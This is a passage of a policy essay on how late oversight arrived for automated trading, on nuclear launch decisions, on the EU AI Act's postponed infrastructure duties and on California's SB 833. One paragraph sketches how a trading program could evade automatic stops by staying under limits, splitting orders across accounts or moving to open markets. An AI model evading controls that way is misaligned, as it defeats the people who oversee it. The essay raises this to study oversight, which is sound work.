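The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted in about a second. Knight would also have needed to set the limit so that ordinary trading didn't trigger it every day.

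The Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. Knight survived with money from new investors and merged with another trading firm the year after the losses.

### How late the rules came

American markets already had an emergency stop at the time of the 2010 Flash Crash, but it was poorly suited to that crash. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index had fallen by 22.6%, and many people blamed computer programs that sold futures automatically as prices dropped. Exchanges introduced market-wide halts in October 1988, after this program trading was already in use but before high-speed trading. By 2010 the first halt required a 10% fall in the Dow before 2:30 p.m., a limit that suited a slower market. On 6 May 2010 the index fell a little over 9%, after 2:30, so the halt was not triggered.

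Within 35 days of the Flash Crash, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for individual large stocks. In November 2010 it adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and enforce financial limits. In 2013 exchanges began to replace the single-stock pauses with "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades too far from a share's recent average price and halts trading if the price stays at the edge of the permitted range. They also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* covers the March 2013 proposal of Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other important trading platforms to test and protect their computer systems. The SEC adopted the regulation in November 2014 and required compliance with most of it a year later.

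It isn't clear when automated trading became widespread. Knight was using automated routing by 2003, but 2007 is a more cautious date for the whole market, because by then the New York Stock Exchange had moved most of its trading from the floor to computers. The table counts calendar years from each date.

| Rule | In force | Gap from 2003 | Gap from 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halts | October 1988 | 15 years early | 19 years early |
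| Single-stock pauses | June 2010 | 7 years | 3 years |
| Market access rule | July 2011 | 8 years | 4 years |
| Limit up-limit down and revised market-wide halts | April 2013 | 10 years | 6 years |
| Regulation SCI | November 2015 | 12 years | 8 years |

These gaps understate how long it took for oversight to work in practice. The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when the firm's router failed. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were sufficient. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, though the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply.

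An earlier accident could have exposed the weakness. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems might also send mistaken orders. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the August 2012 failure, its first enforcement action under the rule. To find out whether oversight worked at Knight before the August 2012 failure, a regulator would have needed to test the stop, for instance with simulated duplicate orders.

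The later rules also had problems. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders found it harder to value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading. The market-wide halts worked better in March 2020. They stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days, and the markets reopened without a computer-driven collapse like the one in 2010.

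### Why late oversight was workable

In terms of the timing condition, oversight came after *c* but before *w*. Trading programs could disrupt the market for years before most of these rules existed. But Americans had already gone without stock trading for four working days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was expensive but bearable, and society could still halt automated trading and change the rules. Several features of markets made this possible, and not all of them carry over to other infrastructure.

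The losses were limited. Knight's shareholders bore most of its losses, and although its trades changed the prices other people got, some of those people gained. Shares that fell in the Flash Crash were worth almost as much half an hour later. These cases don't justify waiting for an accident in general, because a larger market failure could do lasting harm to people's jobs and savings, and a 45-minute failure on a power grid may kill someone.

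Exchanges could also cancel trades, though they did so sparingly. After Knight's failure, they cancelled trades in only six stocks. But if an instruction overloads a transformer and sets it on fire, cancelling the instruction won't undo the damage, and a replacement may take months. Trades would also be harder to reverse if a program had already moved the proceeds somewhere the exchange couldn't reach.

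The SEC and the exchanges already had legal powers, detailed records of trades and staff who understood the market, so they could introduce single-stock pauses in five weeks. Governments building an AI regulator from nothing would first need years to write the law and hire staff. Many countries have experienced electricity regulators, but these know less about how AI systems fail.

The stop was automatic, and CME had set it up before the crash. It responded to prices and orders, so it required no information about how the fund's program worked. This weakens Wiener's conclusion a little. People may not need to get a fast machine's purpose exactly right if an equally fast control limits what the machine can do. But somebody has to choose those limits in advance, and they can choose badly, as happened with the 10% threshold.

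Power grids already use automatic stops such as protective relays, which disconnect damaged lines far faster than an engineer could. A market can pause for five seconds with little harm, but disconnecting a power line pushes electricity onto other lines and may overload them too. If many relays act at once, each may protect its own equipment while together they black out a region, much as trading firms protected themselves in 2010 by leaving the market. A grid therefore needs both a way to stop and a tested way to shed some demand while keeping the rest running.

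Automatic stops are least reliable against a system that tries to avoid being stopped. CME's pause worked because every E-Mini order had to pass through its computers and the fund's program only followed its selling rule. A program with some further aim could learn where the limits were and stay just below them, spread its orders across several accounts, or move to a market that was still open. People already do some of this, and prosecutors took nearly five years to charge Sarao, one man using trading software. Losses from such a program would no longer be limited to the few minutes before someone stopped it, and the authorities may not know which accounts to freeze. The exchange would need to restrict access before the program started trading, because the program might never cause a price movement sudden enough to trigger a pause.

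### AI agents and shared models

The machines in these cases did one narrow job, but financial firms are now adopting AI agents for a wider range of tasks. *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), a Reuters report published by TechCentral, cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial-sector respondents had adopted agents in some form, including 29% that were only piloting them. The uses listed in the report are fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, so the figures do not show how much trading agents carry out.

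The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in the same draft guidance that staff might not notice or be able to stop an agent that strayed from the firm's intentions. It suggested human approval for risky actions, such as transactions above a certain size. The guidance is voluntary. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported in October that the FSB had published 12 "sound practices" for financial firms.

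Requiring people to approve large transactions would help against a single enormous transfer, but it would probably not have prevented either trading failure. The mutual fund had chosen to make its $4.1 billion sale, and the trouble came from how the program carried it out. Knight's 4 million trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a size limit on individual transactions would have let almost all of them through. An agent that can trade therefore also needs limits on its total position and how fast it can act, enforced by something outside the agent.

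Shared reliance on a few AI companies can also make funds more likely to sell at the same time. Suppose each of ten funds has a one-in-ten chance of selling after a news event. If they decide independently, all ten will sell together about once in ten billion such events. If they all follow identical advice from the same model, all ten will sell together about once in ten events. The chance for real funds would fall somewhere in between, since they have different instructions, data and clients. The five-second pause in 2010 helped because buyers returned. If most potential buyers had consulted the same model as the sellers, they might have reached the same conclusion again during the pause and not returned.

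Little public evidence shows how close markets are to this situation. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI in critical functions, though growing use could make them dependent on outside suppliers. Oezcan (2025), from the FSB's secretariat, described the increase in adoption as "not yet transformational" and said existing rules addressed many of the weaknesses. That seems fair for familiar problems such as a supplier's outage, but it is less reassuring about AI systems that trade alike, because authorities have little data to check for them.

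In 2026 regulators' most urgent warnings were about cyberattacks rather than trading decisions. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks to financial stability. On 31 August Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank and the FSB, called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system. He also warned that dependence on a few technology providers could undermine confidence across the system, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

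Trading pauses can stop a collapse in prices, but they offer little protection against that kind of disruption because they cannot restore a model that a hundred banks have lost at once. Supervisors would need to know beforehand which banks had a fallback and, for correlated trading, which firms use the same models to make decisions. The FSB's 2025 survey received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and only a few respondents collected data on AI-related market correlations.

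## Nuclear launch: a human decision reserved in advance

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas exchanges could cancel some of the trades from the Flash Crash. To prevent an AI system from starting a nuclear war, people have to keep it from giving the launch order. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to do so, and as far as anyone outside their governments knows, none had given AI that role when they promised. This is the clearest case of people agreeing on oversight before AI had the capacity that oversight guards against.

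### What the nuclear states have promised

In July 2022, shortly before a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper on responsible practices. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise that October and applied it to decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

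On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed it.

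The 2024 statement is narrower than the 2022 one. In 2022, the three Western states' promise also covered informing the decision, which includes detecting an attack and describing it to the president. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. Neither text defines human control, so an officer who only watches an AI system's warnings on a screen might count as "involvement".

Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024, says that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The advocacy group Encode, which helped to draft the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section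 keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". This claim is stronger than the text. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", which normally states an opinion and creates no enforceable duty. Encode also notes that the policy leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications.

### The vote at the United Nations

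The UN General Assembly first addressed the question on 1 December 2025. Its Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry messages to and from them. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

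The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

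The three governments behind the 2022 promise voted against the resolution even though its text was very close to that promise. Mennesson and Harjani, in RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, report that all three objected that the resolution ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked differences in how states run these systems and how much they disclose. The votes suggest that nuclear states are more willing to make this promise in their own words than to let other countries define it. Given these objections, the votes don't show that anyone wants a machine to order a launch.

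The American position on military AI had also hardened. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) notes that the United States supported a general resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime".

States made little progress in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). On 19 October India, which had abstained the year before, told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from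 the meeting (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, 2026).

### Where an AI could settle the matter first

Most of the work that leads up to a launch decision happens before anyone asks the president. An American response to an apparent attack would run roughly like this:

1. Satellites detect heat that might come from missile engines. Software separates missiles from fires, sunlight and other sources.
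2. Ground radars look for the missiles a few minutes later. Officers compare the two sets of readings and judge whether the attack is real.
3. Officers tell the president how many missiles are coming, where they are heading and how long remains before they land.
4. Advisers present a short list of responses, each with targets that planners chose beforehand.
5. The president chooses, proves his identity with a code, and the order goes to the crews who launch the weapons.

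The Biden–Xi statement reserves only the president's choice in step 5 for a person, so AI could do much of the first four steps without contradicting it. Suppose an AI system classifies the heat signals, writes a summary that reads "attack, 94% confidence, 19 minutes to impact", and selects and ranks two of forty possible responses. The president still decides, but he is choosing between two options the system selected, based on its assessment that an attack is under way. If there is no attack, the most important mistake was the misclassification of the heat signals in step 1.

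Time pressure makes it harder to check the evidence behind the summary. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Detection, assessment and briefing use up part of that time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

AI might give a president more time to think or to telephone the other side, for example if it cut the analysis from five minutes to one. This is a fair argument for using it, and the Western states' complaint about the resolution presumably rests on something like it. But military commands may use the saved minutes to respond faster, especially if they expect their rivals to do the same. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) describes a December 2026 forum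 where speakers feared that AI would leave leaders with less time to defuse a crisis.

The extent of AI's use in this process is secret, but it is no longer marginal. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was referring to analyzing large streams of data. If his staff could no longer do that analysis in time without AI, they would depend on AI at steps 1 to 4, though a person would still decide at step 5.

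### What Stanislav Petrov added

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The computer rated the alarm as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the shift at a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether it was real. After a few minutes he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered it.

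Petrov had no better sensor than the computer did, but he knew things it did not take into account. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He had worked on the system as an engineer, knew it was new, and distrusted it. Colleagues watching the satellites' pictures saw no missiles. He was still far from certain and later put the odds at about even.

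Some invented numbers show why outside knowledge matters so much. Suppose that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in 100,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm means an attack about 9% of the time:

0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

About ten out of eleven alarms are false, even though the system is almost never wrong on any given day. But in a crisis so severe that the daily chance of attack is one in 1,000, the same alarm is right about 99% of the time. The sensors can't detect whether there is such a crisis. Somebody has to judge that from the political situation, which was difficult in September 1983 because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

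An AI system could take politics into account too, but it would have hardly anything to learn from, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Mennesson and Harjani make the related point that a system may do well in simulations but badly in a real emergency. Adding a second sensor helps only if its results can differ from the first's. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and radar data, a single mistake could make the two appear to confirm each other.

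Petrov kept a false report from reaching leaders who would have had minutes to act on it. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence, because he couldn't launch anything and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. Having a person in his post does not guarantee this result. Petrov himself thought that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on. He needed several minutes, knowledge of how the system could fail, evidence from outside it, and a post in which his opinion changed what happened next, which would not exist if the system sent its alarms straight to the president.

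### Twenty seconds, ten seconds, five seconds

There seems to be no public evidence on how long officers spend checking AI-assisted nuclear warnings, but conventional warfare offers a comparison. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the sources said they mainly checked whether the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said such tools only helped analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The accounts are anonymous, so they don't establish how common such brief checks were.

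The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with the help of Maven, the Pentagon platform that later included Claude. With about 20 people, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time. Some decisions take much less thought than others, but that average leaves little time to check the source material.

Reviewers can also stop paying attention well before they run out of time, because of the automation bias that worries grid operators. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation machine from the 1980s. It stopped so often with obscure error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. In one case an operator kept pressing it and unknowingly gave a patient several overdoses. The machine caused six such accidents, three of them fatal, although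 a person had confirmed each treatment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026), by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. The rule would apply by default to people and platforms such as ships. Commanders could waive it, and it would not cover defences against incoming projectiles, some of which have only milliseconds to react.

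Viteznik bases the five-second figure on two kinds of research. In studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars, people could hardly understand the situation in under about three seconds, and kept improving until about seven. In combat studies, a delay of about ten seconds in positional information made targets significantly harder to identify. Five seconds falls between these limits.

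Neither limit fits the task well. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, an officer may see only the AI's conclusion and have to ask for the evidence behind it. The ten-second limit addresses old data, not the time a person needs to think about fresh data. Viteznik acknowledges that research on the military task is scarce and presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders could extend.

Her main example shows another weakness. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft over the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew. The operator had less than ten seconds. Viteznik admits that a five-second rule might not have saved them. The rule might not even have applied, because the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the proposal excludes defences against incoming missiles. When a machine misidentifies a target, the operator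 can therefore also lose the time the rule would have given them to correct the mistake.

The proposal does not limit how many recommendations can arrive together either. If 12 arrived at once, each could be held for the required five seconds, yet the officer would have less than half a second to consider each one. A rule based on her total workload would be harder to satisfy without giving her time to judge. Still, a fixed delay is easier to audit than the Pentagon's current requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an auditor could check the timestamps.

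### Why agreement came early

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a few governments could address much of the danger by themselves. Everyone already agreed that an accidental nuclear war would be a catastrophe. No company earned money from AI that ordered launches, and no customers would have lost a service if governments ruled it out. These conditions are rare in other infrastructure. A power company that forbids AI to control its grid, for example, may give up savings every day.

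The promise also needed almost no lead time, because nuclear states already had codes, trained crews and a chain of command that ended with a person, and it only required them to keep these. Oversight of AI in a hospital or a market still has to be built, often while the people who could do the work by hand are leaving.

Leaders also had a selfish reason to agree, because the promise protects their own power. The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, and its designers considered a system that would retaliate by itself. Even so, the version that entered service in the 1980s, called Perimeter, left the final step to a small crew in a protected bunker. A fairly simple machine could have launched the missiles automatically, without modern AI, but people had decided against it decades before the statements of 2022.

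Governments therefore found it easiest to agree early on the launch decision, the one step that hardly anyone wanted to automate. They disagree much more about warning, planning and advice, where AI is useful and already in use. They met the timing condition for an AI that orders a launch, but may be too late for one that persuades a president to order it.

### What nobody can verify

Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to check whether the software in a command bunker includes an AI model or what happens when it raises an alarm. Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and the state's engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Even the older kind of inspection has lapsed, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026.

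A rival therefore can't confirm that a person still makes the final decision, and confirming that the person has a real choice would be even harder. A record of the president's approval looks the same whether he questioned the warning for ten minutes or accepted it in ten seconds. Resolution 80/23 asks states to voluntarily tell others how they keep control, within the limits of national security, so each state chooses what it reveals.

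Governments could learn more about their own systems by sending warning crews realistic false alarms during exercises, including some that an AI system rates as almost certainly real, and counting how often the crews reject them. They could also repeat the exercises with the AI switched off. Other countries would have to trust the reported results.

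## The EU's oversight rules for infrastructure and their postponement

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI across most of the economy and requires human oversight of some AI in services such as electricity and water. When the EU adopted it, most AI in electricity networks still only gave advice. The oversight duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days before that date a second law came into force and postponed them by 16 months.

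### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III of the Act lists uses that qualify. The annex, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list automated trading.

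According to *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure itself or people's health, safety and property, but the infrastructure can function without it. In draft guidance, the European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Software that manages trouble tickets there would fall outside the rule.

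The imaginary grid company's AI fits this description badly. It balances supply and demand, which the grid needs, and its failure could do far more damage than a faulty fire alarm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the duties, also rewrote the definition. A component now qualifies if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these. A system that only improves efficiency or automates work does not meet the first test, but one whose failure could black out a region seems to meet the second.

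A supplier could still point to the recital and argue that its system is exempt. Guidelines from the Commission might settle the question. Article 6, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish them, with practical examples. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reported that the Commission was consulting on a draft until 23 June.

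### What Article 14 requires of overseers

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person who oversees one must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
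- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and for supporting them.

On paper, Article 14 provides most of what oversight needs, because it lets people detect a problem, challenge a recommendation and stop the system. It does less to help them reverse harm, since overriding an AI system's output doesn't restore power to a district that has already lost it. It also doesn't require anyone to show that the service can continue once the system has halted, so a grid company could comply by installing a stop button that its engineers would be afraid to use.

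### How the date moved

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the member states' governments approved the law on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the law appeared in the EU's official journal "at the very last minute", on 24 July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

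The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards that suppliers would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Keeping the original date would therefore have made compliance much more expensive. This concern is reasonable, because a supplier that has to make oversight "effective" with no agreed standard and no authority to ask may spend a lot of money on the wrong design.

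Europe's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that people would go without important protections while AI was changing quickly, and they wanted any delay kept short. Digital rights groups saw the wider package as a retreat under pressure from industry. Most of these objections concerned people's rights rather than power cuts. Another objection, which applies directly to infrastructure, is that officials and standards bodies missed their deadlines and the EU then gave all companies more time, including those that had done nothing to prepare. Companies that had prepared on time got no legal benefit from spending the money early. If standards are late again in 2027, suppliers can cite this extension when they ask for another.

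The final law improves on the Commission's proposal in one respect, because Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates that companies can plan for. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the arrival of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest possible date.

An exemption for existing systems may matter more than the 16-month delay. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting them. The exemption ends only when the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those sold to a private electricity company have no final deadline. The original Act also exempted existing systems, but the delay gives suppliers another 16 months to qualify. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption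 within a few years, although suppliers have an incentive to describe each change as minor.

### What 16 months could mean

The lead time *L* in the timing condition has grown from 24 months to 40 if counted from the Act's entry into force, and from just over five years to more than six and a half if counted from the 2021 proposal. Both counts assume that oversight works on the day the duties begin. This is optimistic, since Knight Capital's controls failed more than a year after the rule requiring them took effect.

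Suppose the grid company buys a newly released AI system, lets it command power stations from 1 January 2027 (*c*), and could not do without it from 2033 (*w*). Under the original timetable, the oversight duties would have applied five months before *c*. Under the new one, they begin eleven months after *c*, still well before *w*. But the system was on the market before December 2027, so it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If that never happens, the Act sets no date by which this company's oversight must work.

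AI may also improve considerably during the delay. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If it doubles every *d* months, then over 16 months it grows by a factor of

2^(16/*d*)

The research organisation METR, which developed the measure, put *d* at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates are shorter. In January 2026, METR published a figure of 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May, and Anthropic said in June that it was roughly four months.

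| Doubling time | Estimate | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 2.3 | About 5 times |
| 4 months | Anthropic, June 2026 | 4 | 16 times |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 5.5 | About 44 times |

If AI models could complete eight-hour tasks in August 2026, then on the slowest estimate they could complete tasks of about one working week by December 2027. If the length of tasks they could complete doubled every four months, they would reach just over three working weeks by then. These are extrapolations, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours.

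Task length in software does not measure power over infrastructure. Most of METR's tasks involve programming and similar computer work, and a model that gets 16 times better at them has no more access to a substation than before. Giving a mediocre model permission to operate breakers increases its capacity for control far more. The estimates are also usually based on a 50% success rate. No grid operator would accept a system that fails half the time, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. The doubling estimates are therefore better evidence of how quickly AI could become dangerous to a grid from outside than of when companies will trust it to run one.

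### The case for waiting

The best-known argument against hurrying comes from "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI by familiar methods, and that it will change society over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity as one.

They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working routines around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. They cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did much worse in independent testing than its developer had claimed. A hospital that learns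 this becomes more cautious about the next tool. On this view, a model's score can double several times before any hospital or grid company lets it make an important decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people should control AI mainly where they deploy it. A model that writes an email usually can't tell whether the sender will use it for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan for fraud wherever the text came from. Similarly, a grid company can limit what commands its equipment will accept, whichever model sends them. It can also withhold permissions until a system has proved reliable in less important work. For a badly designed AI system to suddenly run everything and cause a catastrophe, people would have to have skipped all of these steps.

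They favor resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage. They prefer this to restricting AI early based on uncertain forecasts, partly because restrictions could leave a few companies in control of the most capable models. If one of those companies or its safeguards failed, many people would suffer at once.

Evidence from power grids supports much of this. Most operators in the IEA's survey did not use AI in real time. Europe's grids still have safety rules while Article 14 is postponed, because EU law already requires electricity system operators to plan how to restore power after a blackout and to test parts of those plans.

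Another argument against early rules is that they may lock in the wrong remedy. The Commission wrote its proposal more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Article 14 best suits a system that produces one recommendation at a time, which a person can accept or reject. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. In the 2026 law's list of codes for the bodies that certify AI, "Agentic AI" appears only under "other emerging AI technologies". Regulation can also become entrenched, as Collingridge warned that technologies do, because companies that have paid for software, audits and staff to satisfy a rule have a reason to defend it even after it stops being useful.

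### Replies to the case for waiting

Slow adoption protects a grid company only from AI that it installs. An AI agent with internet access and enough hacking skill could reach infrastructure that nobody had deployed it in, much as the attackers in Ukraine used remote access in 2015. It would not need the operators to trust it or redesign their control room. In the timing condition, *c* could then arrive while adoption was still close to zero.

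This is a serious gap in the argument from slow adoption, but keeping the original date would not have fixed it. Annex III covers systems that suppliers intend to be used in infrastructure, so an outside agent does not count as high-risk merely because it can break in. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the best defence is still at the grid company, which can disconnect equipment from the internet and use AI to find its own weaknesses. That seems right, provided the company takes these steps before an outside agent breaks in.

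Adoption in dangerous fields is also slow partly because regulators demand evidence. A drug company, for example, can't sell a new medicine just because its managers trust it. If governments postpone rules because adoption is slow, they may remove one cause of the slowness. Competition could weaken the other causes, since a company whose rivals save money by automating will feel pressure to do the same.

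Resilience, like oversight, takes preparation, because staff need training, equipment and drills before an emergency to be able to restore power without AI. The disagreement about resilience is narrower than it looks, because someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could oppose Article 14 and still want these preparations to be compulsory now. The amending law postpones the oversight duties and does not require these preparations in the meantime.

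The EU proposed and adopted its changes to the Act in less than eight months, so a mistaken rule is evidently easier to correct than a power station. But these changes mostly eased the demands on companies, and a proposal to tighten the same rules might face more resistance and take longer.

### California's SB 833

California considered a simpler rule in a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. He wrote it because the state had no standard approach to human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, so safety practices varied between sectors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025).

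The bill's last version, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), required state agencies to have a person monitor their infrastructure AI in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out, starting no later than 1 July 2026. It applied to any AI that an agency used to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, so nobody would have had to decide whether the AI was a safety component. Each agency also had to appoint at least one trained employee to run the oversight and assess the systems every year. But the bill covered only state agencies, and private companies deliver most of California's electricity.

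Nobody can approve thousands of rapid adjustments one by one, so the bill needed an exception. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows how the exception's wording changed as the bill went through the legislature. At first, the oversight duty did not apply to an existing system if the resulting pause would destabilise it. In the last version, an agency's own overseers could drop prior approval for any system, new or existing, if they found approval "substantially disruptive". They would then have to review the system's actions periodically, though the bill set no interval. The new exception was broader, but it kept the duty to monitor in real time, which the old one had removed along with prior approval.

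Fast systems would qualify for this exception most easily, but periodic review helps least with them. A monthly review of Knight Capital's router would have found the fault weeks after the damage. Automatic limits set in advance would have been more useful for such systems than either approval or review, but the bill did not require them.

The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0. McNerney then removed a requirement that organisations report AI accidents, which industry groups had objected to most, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill by 15 votes to 0. The bill stopped at the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, which considers costs. The committee's *SB 833* (2025) estimated that agencies might together have to spend tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year, partly on six full-time staff.

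On 13 August 2026, the committee declined to send the bill to a vote of the full Assembly. The deadline that the bill would have set for agencies had passed six weeks earlier. The legislative history lists no reason for the decision. The bill had earlier won an unopposed vote, but its cost probably counted against it.

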